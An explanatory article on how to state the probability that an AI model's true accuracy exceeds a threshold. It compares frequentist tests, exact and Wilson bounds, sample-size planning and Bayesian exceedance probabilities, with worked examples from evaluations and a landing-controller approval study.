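# Stating the probability that a model's accuracy exceeds a threshold

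## What it means to say that a model is above a threshold

In an AI evaluation, testers give a model a set of questions or tasks and count how many it gets right. They often compare the resulting accuracy with a threshold to decide, for example, whether the model can do a job or whether it needs stricter safeguards. The questions are only a sample, and a different set of equally good ones would have produced a somewhat different score, so a model near the threshold can score above or below it by luck. Statisticians have several ways to express how confident one can be, given a score, that the model really is above the threshold. They disagree about which to use, and even about whether "the probability that the model is above 80%" is meaningful.

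Developers rely on such thresholds in safety decisions. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document describing the model's testing, Anthropic set two thresholds for a pair of long virology tasks. A score under 50% would rule out the ability that calls for the company's "ASL-3" safeguards, a score over 80% would count as reaching it, and anything in between would lead to more evaluation. For a separate virology test with images, the threshold was 22.1%, the average score of human experts. The model scored 0.604 on a suite of AI research tasks with a threshold of 0.6, and it solved 21 of 45 problems on a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A narrow margin over or under a threshold is stronger evidence when the score is based on more tasks.

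### Observed accuracy and true accuracy

An *item* is one question or task in the test set, which the model gets either right or wrong. A *fixed model* is one whose weights (the numbers learned in training), prompt and settings do not change between measurements. A fixed model may still solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from sampling some questions and not others. Retraining with a new random seed would add variation between models, but this does not affect a claim about a fixed one.

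If a model gets k of n items right, its *observed accuracy* is k/n. To say that the model is above a *threshold* t is to say that its *true accuracy* θ (theta), which testers cannot observe and must estimate, is greater than t. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population, so θ is the model's average score over that whole population. A tester might instead care only about the items in the test set, and want the model's average score over endless reruns on those items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls the population average generalized accuracy and the fixed-set average benchmark accuracy. The two need different error bars.

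A model that scores 85% against a threshold of 80% could have answered 17 of 20 questions correctly, 85 of 100, or 850 of 1,000. Tests of all these sizes exist. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) analyse a tool-use test with 20 questions. They also contrast MLE-Bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and FrontierMath, which has around 300 problems, with older benchmarks that have hundreds or thousands of questions. The newer tests are small because expert-made items are expensive. One set of 510 labelled contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

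One more mistake would have put the model at exactly 80% on the 20-item test. It would have taken five more on the 100-item test and fifty more on the 1,000-item test.

### How far a score strays by chance

Suppose that each item is an independent draw from the population and that the model answers it once. The model then has chance θ of getting it right, however much the items differ in difficulty, and the number of right answers X follows the *binomial distribution*:

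P(X = k | θ) = C(n, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The vertical bar means "given". The product θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of one particular sequence of k right and n − k wrong answers, and C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) is the number of such sequences. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% gets 17 out of 20 with probability 1,140 × 0.8¹⁷ × 0.2³ ≈ 0.21. Its most likely score, 16 out of 20, has a probability of 0.22. The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Where items form a *cluster*, such as several questions about one passage of text, the answers tend to be right or wrong together, and the formula usually understates the spread of scores.

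Over many tests of the same size, X averages nθ with a standard deviation of √(nθ(1 − θ)) items. Dividing by n turns counts into accuracies and gives the *standard error*, a measure of how far observed accuracy typically falls from true accuracy:

SE = √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

| Score | Right answers above the 80% line | SE if θ = 80% | SE if θ = 85% | Distance from the line, in SEs at θ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
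| 17/20 | 1 | 8.9 points | 8.0 points | 0.56 |
| 85/100 | 5 | 4.0 points | 3.6 points | 1.25 |
| 850/1,000 | 50 | 1.3 points | 1.1 points | 3.95 |

The gap between score and threshold is five percentage points in every row. On 20 items, that is about half a standard error, and a model whose true accuracy is exactly at the threshold would often score that far from it by chance. On 1,000 items, it is nearly four standard errors, which chance alone almost never produces. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. It is largest when accuracy is 50%. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, on which a model at 50% has a standard error of 4 points.

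Since θ is unknown, an analyst has to substitute another value for it. For a comparison with a threshold, the natural choice is t. The usual choice for error bars is the observed accuracy, which works well in the middle of the scale and badly at the ends. After a score of 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about θ. Bowyer and colleagues use this case to show that the usual error bars can fail on small tests.

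The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's figures. Solving 21 of 45 problems is an accuracy of 47% with a standard error of 7.4 points. If the score of 0.604, against a threshold of 0.6, were a plain share of correct answers, the test would need about 15,000 items to reduce one standard error to the 0.004 margin. Anthropic based its conclusion on those two scores, a survey of its staff, and their impressions of the model on longer tasks.

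### Pass probability, p-value and exceedance probability

A standard error describes spread. To make a statement about a threshold, the analyst has to choose a probability to report. Readers and writers of evaluation reports easily confuse three such probabilities.

The *pass probability*, P(k/n ≥ t | θ), is the chance that observed accuracy, k/n, will reach the threshold t if the model's true accuracy is θ. A tester can calculate it before running the test to find out how often a test of a given size would pass a model whose true accuracy meets the threshold or falls below it. With 100 items and a threshold of 80%, a model whose true accuracy is 85% passes 93% of the time, and one at 75% passes 15% of the time. With only 20 items, the figures are 83% and 41%.

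The *p-value*, P(X ≥ k | θ = t), is the probability that a model whose true accuracy is exactly at the threshold would score at least as high as the tested model did. For a score of 85 out of 100 and a threshold of 80%, the p-value is 0.13, meaning that a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get 85 or more right in about one test out of eight. This p-value is one-sided because it counts only scores at or above the observed one. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, consider a one-sided p-value appropriate when the practical question is one-sided, as it is when a report claims that a model is above a threshold. They also stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including that nobody selected the result for presentation because it looked good. A team that tried five prompts and reported the best score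 would break that assumption.

The *exceedance probability*, P(θ > t | k), is the probability that true accuracy θ is above the threshold t, given the score k. Calculating it requires a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ that expresses what the analyst considered plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the score gives an updated distribution, the *posterior*, and the exceedance probability is the part of the posterior that lies above t. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for AI evaluation. In that paper, θ is the rate at which a model passes one particular prompt over repeated runs, but the formula also applies to accuracy on a whole test. With a flat prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, a score of 85 out of 100 gives an exceedance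 probability of 0.88.

Only the exceedance probability is a probability about the model. In the pass probability and the p-value, θ, the model's true accuracy, is to the right of the bar, which means that it is taken as given and the score is uncertain. In the exceedance probability, the score is given and θ is uncertain. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value is calculated by assuming that the hypothesis under test is true, so it cannot be the probability of that hypothesis.

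One minus the p-value is not, in general, the probability that a model is above the threshold. For a score of 85 out of 100 and a threshold of 80%, it is 0.87, which is close to the exceedance probability of 0.88 because the latter was calculated with a flat prior. A different prior can give a very different probability. Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, 900 with a true accuracy of exactly 80% and 100 with a true accuracy of 90%. The developer picks one at random, and it gets 85 of 100 items right. If all the models took the test, about 43 of the 900 and about 3 of the 100 would get that score, so the probability that the chosen model is above the threshold is about 7%. If 100 models were at 80% and 900 at 90%, the same score would give a probability of 86%. The p-value is 0.13 in both cases because it depends only on the score, the test size and the threshold.

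Training in statistics only partly prevents this mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found that some people in every group read p-values as probabilities of hypotheses. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. The studies differed too much in their questions and participants for the reviewers to pool the results, and some questionnaires were unclear or wrong, so the exact error rates deserve less weight than the fact that the same error appears across six decades of surveys.

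### Intervals, coverage and the three views

Many reports give a range around the score. A *confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The simplest procedure takes the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for 85 out of 100 gives 78% to 92%. A method's *coverage* is how often its intervals actually contain the true value over repeated samples. The single range from 78% to 92% either contains θ or does not, and Greenland and colleagues reject the common reading that it has a 95% chance of containing θ.

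A *credible interval* does permit that reading, because it contains a stated share of the posterior probability. With a flat prior, the 95% credible interval for 85 out of 100 runs from 77% to 91%. The two ranges are nearly the same here, but "there is a 95% probability that true accuracy lies in this range" follows only from the credible interval, and only for someone who accepts the prior. Lytsy and colleagues describe a survey in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. One was a threshold claim, that the true mean had at least a 95% probability of being above zero. About 2% recognised all six as false, and more experienced respondents did no better.

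There are three main views of what to report. Frequentists treat θ as a fixed number that has no probability, so they report how the test would behave over repeated use, which they calculate with exact binomial tests. Bayesians hold that probability can describe uncertainty about a fixed quantity, so they report the exceedance probability and accept that someone must choose a prior. Advocates of the bootstrap repeatedly resample the existing results with replacement and report how much the score varies, which avoids an explicit prior but assumes that those results represent all the items that weren't on the test. The dispute is partly about what a probability can refer to and partly about which assumptions an analyst should have to defend. It matters most in practice for small tests, because they provide the least evidence about θ.

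## First view: report how the test would behave

Frequentists need no prior because they report how a test behaves, not how likely a model is to be above the threshold. A developer who expects a model to do well and a regulator who expects it to do badly get the same p-value from 85 right answers out of 100. They do have to agree that the score follows a binomial distribution. In *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin (2013) considers this assumption unusually safe because analysts can often be sure that the distribution is an accurate description of their data, not just an approximation. Thulin adds that some regulatory authorities insist on exact binomial intervals.

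Frequentist methods also let a tester fix the error rate before the model answers any items. For example, the tester can design a rule under which a model whose true accuracy is 80% or lower passes at most 5% of the time. That limit holds for any model, regardless of prior beliefs about it, so a safety policy can specify it in advance. Li and Yu (2026) take this approach with medical-image classifiers in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*. They set a 5% limit on the chance of issuing any false certificate and fix their list of candidate decision rules before looking at the outcomes. Because they test many claims at once, they divide the 5% among the tests, which left about 0.004% for each test in one of their skin-lesion analyses.

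The guarantee holds only if the tester follows the plan. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in businesses, uses development data to choose the cut-off that decides which cases the system handles without human review. It then freezes the cut-off and computes a 95% lower bound on the success rate from separate, held-out cases. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) requires developers to choose their candidate release rules independently of the validation sample. It also warns that re-checking an ordinary bound as results accumulate breaks the guarantee. Sequential tests are designed to avoid this problem.

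### The pass probability as a curve

The simplest rule passes a model if its observed accuracy reaches the threshold. On n items the model then needs at least c right answers, where c is n × t rounded up to a whole number. Adding up the binomial probabilities of all the passing scores gives the pass probability:

P(k/n ≥ t | θ) = P(X ≥ c | θ) = Σ C(n, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = c, c + 1, …, n

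For any one test size, this is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as true accuracy rises. With a threshold of 80%, it passes through these points:

| Items | θ = 75% | 78% | 80% | 82% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.93 | >0.99 |
| 1,000 | <0.001 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.95 | >0.999 | >0.999 |

More items make the curve steeper. Near the threshold, one extra percentage point of true accuracy adds about 4 points to the pass probability on 20 items, 10 points on 100 and 32 points on 1,000. A long test therefore separates a model at 78% from one at 82% fairly well, while a 20-item test hardly separates them.

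The column for 80% behaves differently because a model exactly at the threshold passes about half the time however long the test is. When n × t is a whole number, its pass probability is never below one half, because a binomial distribution whose mean is a whole number has a median equal to its mean. (*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this fact in a proof about exact bounds.) When n × t is not whole, rounding up makes passing slightly harder, and the probability can fall below one half, for example to 0.46 on 24 items. The probability approaches one half as n grows. Adding items only narrows the range of accuracies around the threshold for which the result is close to a coin toss.

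Rounding also makes the pass probability move in steps as the test grows. Take a model with a true accuracy of 85% and a rule that requires at least 80%:

| Items | Right answers needed | Wrong answers allowed | Pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 21 | 17 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 22 | 18 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 23 | 19 | 4 | 0.74 |
| 24 | 20 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 0.84 |

Tests of 20 to 24 items all allow four mistakes, so the model's chance of passing falls as items are added. Dropping two faulty questions from a 24-item test therefore raises this model's chance of passing from 0.71 to 0.77. At 24 items, scoring at least 80% requires 20 right answers, which is 83.3%. At 25 items the rule allows a fifth mistake, and the pass probability jumps back up. On short tests, the rule is clearer as a count of right answers than as a percentage.

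### The exact binomial test

To show that a model is above the threshold, the tester must require a score that a model exactly at the threshold would rarely reach. The *exact binomial test* does this with the p-value, P(X ≥ k | θ = t). The tester chooses a significance level α, commonly 5%, before the test and declares the model above the threshold if the p-value is α or less. The calculation uses θ = t because a model below the threshold would reach the same score even less often.

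For 17 right answers out of 20 and a threshold of 80%, the p-value is the sum of four binomial probabilities, for scores of 17, 18, 19 and 20:

0.205 + 0.137 + 0.058 + 0.012 ≈ 0.41

A model whose true accuracy is exactly 80% would do at least this well in two tests out of five, so the score is very weak evidence that the model is above 80%. The same observed accuracy on longer tests gives much smaller p-values:

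| Score | p-value | Score needed at α = 5% | Chance that a model at 80% reaches it | Chance that a model at 85% reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17/20 | 0.41 | 20 | 1.2% | 4% |
| 85/100 | 0.13 | 87 | 4.7% | 35% |
| 850/1,000 | 0.00003 | 822 | 4.3% | 99% |

On a 20-item test, a model must get every item right to pass. A model with 80% accuracy would get 19 or more right 6.9% of the time, which is over the 5% limit on false passes. Requiring all 20 lowers the false-pass rate to 1.2%. Because scores are whole numbers, the rate can seldom be set to exactly 5%.

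The last column is the test's *power*, the chance that a model passes when its accuracy really is above the threshold, here by five points. On 20 items the power is 4%, so a failure is almost no evidence about whether the model is above the threshold. A score of 17 out of 20 also doesn't show that the model is below 80%, because a model at exactly 80% would get 17 or fewer right 79% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none, since a small enough evaluation can't detect any difference.

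### The same test as a lower bound

A p-value answers a question about one threshold. Readers may care about another, and a lower bound on true accuracy serves them all at once. The exact one is the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, after the statisticians who published it in 1934. The one-sided 95% version is the value L that solves

P(X ≥ k | θ = L) = 0.05

L is the true accuracy at which a score of k or better would have a 5% probability. It equals the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which software can compute. For the three scores above, the bounds are 65.6%, 77.8% and 83.0%. Only the last bound is above 80%, and it belongs to the only score that passed the exact test.

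The two methods always agree. Write g(θ) for P(X ≥ k | θ), the chance that a model with true accuracy θ gets at least k items right. We can model each answer by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and counting the item as right when the number is below θ. Raising θ can then turn wrong answers into right ones but never the reverse, so g increases with θ. The p-value is g(t), and L is defined by g(L) = 0.05. Since g is increasing, g(t) ≤ 0.05 exactly when t ≤ L. So the test places the model above the threshold at the 5% level if and only if the 95% lower bound is at or above the threshold.

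*AgentAssay* (2026) uses this idea in a pass rule for AI agents, under which an agent passes only if the lower end of its confidence interval reaches the required success rate. If an agent passes when its true rate is below the threshold, its whole interval lies above the true rate. An exact two-sided 95% interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time, and at most 2.5% of the time in each direction. Only a miss above the true rate can produce a false pass, so an agent below the threshold has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

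Exactness makes the interval longer. By Thulin's approximation, the average length of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is 2z√(θ(1 − θ)/n) + 1/n, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The first term is the length expected from the standard error. The extra 1/n is five percentage points on 20 items and a tenth of a point on 1,000. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user must strictly guarantee the stated confidence level.

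### The Wilson interval

One of the alternatives that Brown and colleagues recommend is the *Wilson interval*, from 1927. It replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve but avoids the worst fault of the usual error bars, which take their standard error from the observed accuracy. Wilson's method keeps every value of θ that lies within z standard errors of the score, with the standard error worked out from θ itself:

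|k/n − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With p̂ (p-hat) for the observed accuracy k/n, they are:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For a two-sided 95% interval, z is 1.96. For a one-sided 95% lower bound, z is 1.645 and the analyst uses only the minus sign. The formula fits in a spreadsheet cell. For the three scores, it gives lower bounds of 67.8%, 78.2% and 83.0%, compared with exact bounds of 65.6%, 77.8% and 83.0%. For a perfect 20 out of 20, where the usual error bars have zero width, it gives 88.1%, compared with an exact bound of 86.1%.

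Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals to Clopper–Pearson intervals for AI evaluations because Wilson intervals are shorter and their coverage on small tests is usually close to the stated level. They use SciPy's `binomtest` function in Python, which computes both. The default test is two-sided, so an analyst who wants the one-sided bound has to specify a one-sided test.

The choice between the two methods can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model gets 19 out of 20 against a threshold of 80%. The one-sided Wilson lower bound is 80.4%, so the model passes, but the exact bound is 78.4%, so it fails. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 80% has a 6.9% chance of scoring 19 or more, so the Wilson rule exceeds its 5% limit on false passes here. Brown and colleagues mainly studied two-sided intervals, and they caution that the binomial distribution's skew can cause larger errors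 in one-sided ones. The proof in *AgentAssay* uses the exact interval, but the software uses Wilson's. The exact bound is safer when a policy guarantees a maximum false-pass rate, though Wilson's interval is usually better for error bars on a chart.

### Choosing the number of items

A tester can work all this out before testing and choose n to suit the decision. The tester sets a threshold t, a significance level α, and an assumed true accuracy θ at which the model should pass. For each possible n, the tester finds the smallest score whose lower bound exceeds t, and then the probability that a model with accuracy θ reaches that score. The test is long enough when this probability, the power, is at least 80%. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses the same calculation to predict, before collecting any certification data, how likely a system is to earn an exact certificate that its error rate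 is below a target.

A formula based on the normal curve gives a good first guess:

n ≈ [(z₁√(t(1 − t)) + z₂√(θ(1 − θ)))/(θ − t)]²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For a threshold of 80% and a true accuracy of 85%, the formula gives 367 items. Krishnamoorthy and Peng's *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* gives the exact answer as 365. The 100-item test in the running example, which has a power of 35%, is therefore less than a third of the size needed for 80% power.

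The formula is only a guide because power also moves in steps. In an example from the documentation for SAS statistics software, an airline wants to show that fewer than 30% of its flights are late, when the true figure is 20%. The exact test has a power of 0.804 with 119 flights but only 0.762 with 122, and it stays above 0.8 only from 130 flights on. *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs* (A'Hern, 2001) describes a worse anomaly, which exact tables avoid. Researchers who plan a clinical trial with the normal approximation can accept a treatment even though the trial's final confidence interval still contains the low success rate they designed it to rule out.

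#### A worked case: KinyaMed

In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) plans an evaluation of an AI system that would sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by urgency. The plan requires the lower end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval to exceed the threshold, which amounts to a one-sided test at 2.5%. Power must be at least 80% at the chosen sample size and at each of the next nine sizes, so that the plan doesn't depend on a size where power happens to be high. The requirements include one for overall accuracy and one for critical recall, the share of truly critical cases that the system labels critical, which can be treated as accuracy on critical cases alone.

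The table sets Bayizere's figures beside a recalculation from the same assumptions. The formula now uses 1.96 for z₁.

| Measure | Threshold | Assumed true value | Items in the plan | Right answers needed | Power | Items by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 86% | 710 | 603 (84.9%) | 0.81 | 683 |
| Critical recall | 91% | 93% | 1,535 | 1,419 (92.4%) | 0.82 | 1,504 |
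| Critical recall | 91% | 95% | 365 | 343 (94.0%) | 0.85 | 346 |
| Critical recall | 91% | 97% | 145 | 139 (95.9%) | 0.85 | 138 |

All four sizes meet the plan's requirements, but some are slightly larger than necessary. The plan uses 365 items where 352 would satisfy the rule, and 145 where 142 would. Every size is a multiple of five, so the search probably moved in steps of five. The formula's results are 2% to 5% too low.

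The three rows for critical recall have the same threshold and differ only in the recall the planner assumes the system has. Lowering that assumption from 95% to 93% more than quadruples the number of test items needed, and raising it to 97% cuts the number by 60%. The number changes this much because the formula divides by the square of the margin between the assumed recall and the threshold. As assumed recall rises, the margin grows from two to four to six points, while the numerator falls only from 0.78 to 0.74 to 0.70. Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many items. Singh finds the same rule in comparisons between a compressed model and its original. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, showing that the two are within two points of each other takes about 2,164 items, and showing that they are within one point takes 8,656.

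If a planner overestimates a model's accuracy, the model will pass less often than planned. If Bayizere collected 365 critical cases on the assumption of 95% recall and the system's true recall was 93%, the system would pass only 27% of the time, despite being above the threshold. In SAS's airline example, with 119 flights, power is 0.92 if the true rate of late arrivals is 18% but 0.62 if it is 22%. It is therefore risky to base θ on a forecast of the model's accuracy. A better choice is the lowest accuracy at which failing the model would be a serious mistake, because any better model will pass more often than planned.

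Bayizere also warns that these sizes are minimums. The calculation treats items as independent, but the project's own test rows are not independent, because software generated them from a small number of sentences.

### Is it the probability that readers want?

The main objection to frequentist statements is that few readers are looking for the information they provide. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model, or whether it needs stricter safeguards, wants to know how likely the model's accuracy is to be above the threshold, given its score. The p-value is not that probability, which in the example of the developer with 1,000 models also depended on the mix of models.

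A strict test does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the same developer, with 900 models at exactly 80% and 100 at 90%, gives all of them the 100-item test and passes those that score 87 or more. About 42 of the 900 pass by luck, along with about 88 of the 100. Fewer than 5% of the models that should fail have passed, as the test was designed to ensure. Yet about a third of the models that passed are not above the threshold, so a reader would be wrong to take "significant at the 5% level" to mean that a passing model has a 95% chance of being above 80%.

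A frequentist can reply that the missing information is the mix of models, which can't be learned from any score. Anyone who knows the mix can calculate the probability by combining it with the test's false-pass rate and power, as the last paragraph did. Where nobody knows the mix, as with a new kind of model, the probability that a model is above the threshold depends partly on a guess, which may be made by a developer with an interest in the answer. The error rates don't depend on the mix, and a policy-maker can adjust them. For example, if a third is too large a share of passing models that should have failed, the developer can set α at 1%, which raises the passing score to 90. About 5 models then pass by luck and 58 on merit, so the share drops to 8%, but 42 of the 100 good models now fail.

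This reply is convincing for a rule that a company or regulator will apply to many models, where a known rate of mistakes matters most, but less so for a single decision. Board members considering one model that scored 85 out of 100 must act on some belief about that model, and the p-value of 0.13 does not give them one. If they use the p-value anyway, they will informally combine it with their own unwritten expectations.

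## Second view: report a probability about the model

Bayesians can give the board members the probability they want. With a flat prior, if the model gets 85 of 100 answers right, the probability that its accuracy exceeds 80% is 0.88, and the probability that it falls short is 0.12.

The board can combine that number with costs. Suppose that deploying a model above the threshold brings a gain of B, deploying one below it brings a loss of C, and holding back brings neither. Deployment then has a positive expected value when

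P(θ > t | k) > C/(B + C)

If a bad deployment does four times as much harm as a good one brings benefit, the exceedance probability must be at least 0.80, which the model meets. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the requirement rises to 0.90, and the model falls short. A p-value can't replace the exceedance probability in this comparison. The evaluator can report the probability and leave each reader to weigh the harm and benefit. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) recommends a similar separation for software that scores a language model's outputs: when safety standards tighten, the operator should change the decision rule and leave the scorer's training alone.

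The posterior also shows how far below the threshold a model's accuracy might be. With the flat prior, the chance that true accuracy is under 70% is 9% after 17 right answers out of 20, and about 0.03% after 85 out of 100. If larger shortfalls cause more harm, these figures may matter more than the probability of exceeding the threshold.

Another advantage is that the exceedance probability doesn't depend on when the tester planned to stop. The p-value of 0.41 for 17 out of 20 assumes a test of exactly 20 items. If the tester had planned to stop at the third mistake, and it came on item 20, the p-value for the same answers would be 0.24. The exceedance probability is 0.63 under both plans, because the probability of the observed answers is proportional to θ¹⁷(1 − θ)³ either way. Frequentists reply that the plan should matter, since it affects how often a tester reaches a wrong conclusion.

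The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) covers Bayesian methods for a trial's primary inference. It also advises on success criteria and on evaluating how a trial design would perform, so companies that use a Bayesian analysis are still expected to address frequentist questions.

### From a flat prior to a posterior

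Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data and rescales the result so that it integrates to 1. A flat prior has a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so after k right answers out of n the posterior density is proportional to

θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The posterior is a *beta distribution*. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, so the flat prior is Beta(1, 1) and the posterior is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). For any beta prior, the analyst adds the number of right answers to a and the number of wrong answers to b. The prior's a and b therefore act like counts of right and wrong answers from an imaginary earlier test. Statisticians call these imaginary answers *pseudo-observations*.

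For 17 out of 20, the posterior is Beta(18, 4), with a mean of 18/22, or 81.8%. The exceedance probability is the area above 80%, which is 0.63. In Python's SciPy library, `beta.sf(0.8, 18, 4)` computes it.

No integration is necessary, because the area equals a binomial probability:

P(θ > t | k) = P(Bin(n + 1, t) ≤ k)

Here Bin(n + 1, t) is the number of right answers that a model with true accuracy t gives on a test with one extra item. To see why, suppose we draw n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is θ, which we can draw this way because its prior is flat. Each of the others represents an item, which the model gets right if the item's number is below θ. A score of k means that exactly k numbers are below θ, so θ is the (k + 1)th smallest of the n + 1. All the numbers come from the same distribution, so learning that θ is the (k + 1)th smallest doesn't change how likely the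 (k + 1)th smallest is to be above t. It is above t exactly when at most k of the n + 1 numbers are below t. Each number has probability t of being below t, so the count of numbers below t is binomial.

For 17 out of 20 and a threshold of 80%, the analyst needs the chance that Bin(21, 0.8) is 17 or less. Subtracting the probabilities of 18, 19, 20 and 21 gives

1 − (0.192 + 0.121 + 0.048 + 0.009) ≈ 0.63

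The same calculation gives 0.88 for 85 out of 100 and 0.99998 for 850 out of 1,000. The claim is somewhat more likely than not given the 20-item score, and almost certain given the 1,000-item score.

### One imaginary answer apart

These figures are close to one minus the exact p-value:

| Score | One minus the p-value | Exceedance probability, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 17/20 | 0.589 | 0.630 |
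| 85/100 | 0.871 | 0.881 |
| 850/1,000 | 0.99997 | 0.99998 |

The gap is (1 − t) × P(X = k | θ = t). For a threshold of 80%, that is a fifth of the probability of getting the observed score if the model's true accuracy is 80%. The gap shrinks as the test gets longer because any single score becomes less likely. *P-value* (2018) compares the two approaches for medical trials that test whether a drug's response rate exceeds a threshold. The posterior probability that the drug falls short of the threshold lies almost on a straight line when plotted against the p-value.

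The prior Beta(0, 1) removes the gap. It gives the posterior Beta(k, n − k + 1). By the same link between beta and binomial probabilities, the posterior's area above t is 1 − P(X ≥ k | θ = t), or one minus the p-value. The prior's density is proportional to 1/θ, which rises so steeply as θ approaches zero that the total area under it is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. The posterior is still proper if the model gets at least one item right.

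The flat prior differs from Beta(0, 1) by one imaginary right answer, so the frequentist and the Bayesian with a flat prior also differ by one answer. That is 5% of the data on a 20-item test and 0.1% on a 1,000-item test. Thulin similarly describes the exact lower bound as the flat-prior bound with the prior information removed. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) adds that the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval corresponds to a Beta(1, 0) prior. Each end therefore uses the prior that moves it outwards, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

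For one minus the p-value to be the exceedance probability, a reader would need to hold a prior under which the model's accuracy is probably close to zero, and few people believe that about a modern AI model. The prior that makes the two agree also depends on the test plan. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) shows that if the tester stops at a set number of mistakes, this prior is the limit of Beta(a, a) as a shrinks towards zero.

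### Predicting the next test

A regulator may plan to repeat the evaluation with new items and want to know the chance that the model will pass. Putting the observed accuracy of 85% into the pass-probability formula gives the wrong answer, because it treats an estimate as a known fact. A Bayesian averages the pass probability over every value of θ, weighted by the posterior. The result is the *beta-binomial distribution*. With a flat prior and m new items from the same population, the probability of y right answers is

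P(Y = y | k) = C(m, y) × B(k + 1 + y, n − k + 1 + m − y)/B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

For whole numbers, B(a, b) is (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)!. Adding up the passing scores after a first result of 85 out of 100 gives these chances of reaching 80% again:

| New items | If true accuracy were known to be 85% | Given only the score of 85/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | >0.999 | 0.873 |

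On a 1,000-item test, the mistake makes the chance of failing look like almost zero when it is about one in eight. A test that long would measure the model's accuracy precisely, but that accuracy is still uncertain. The posterior for θ has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, while chance variation in 1,000 new items adds only about 1.1. The chance of passing can't rise above about 0.88, the probability that the model's accuracy is above the threshold, however long the new test is.

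### Approving a landing controller

In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) base a deployment rule on the exceedance probability. They train software to land a simulated aircraft-like vehicle in two dimensions, with random starting conditions and disturbances. A landing counts as safe only if the vehicle stays within limits on position, vertical and horizontal speed, and pitch, and both landing legs make contact. They require a true safe-landing rate of at least 95%.

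Jiang and Yang call the exceedance probability the "posterior approval probability", q. They motivate it with two controllers, one with 10 safe landings out of 10 and the other with 200 out of 200. With the paper's flat prior and 95% threshold, a perfect record over n landings gives q = 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This is 0.99997 for the second controller but only 0.43 for the first, which is therefore more likely than not to be below the requirement.

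The rule updates q after every simulated landing. It approves the controller if q is at least 0.95, rejects it if q is 0.05 or less, and otherwise continues testing. It makes no decision before 30 landings and stops testing at 100. Jiang and Yang applied it to 12 saved controllers from two training algorithms, PPO and SAC, after different amounts of training. The table shows half of them, and the number in each name is the number of training steps in millions.

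| Controller | Safe landings | q | Landings before stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | 0.0123 | 32 | Reject |
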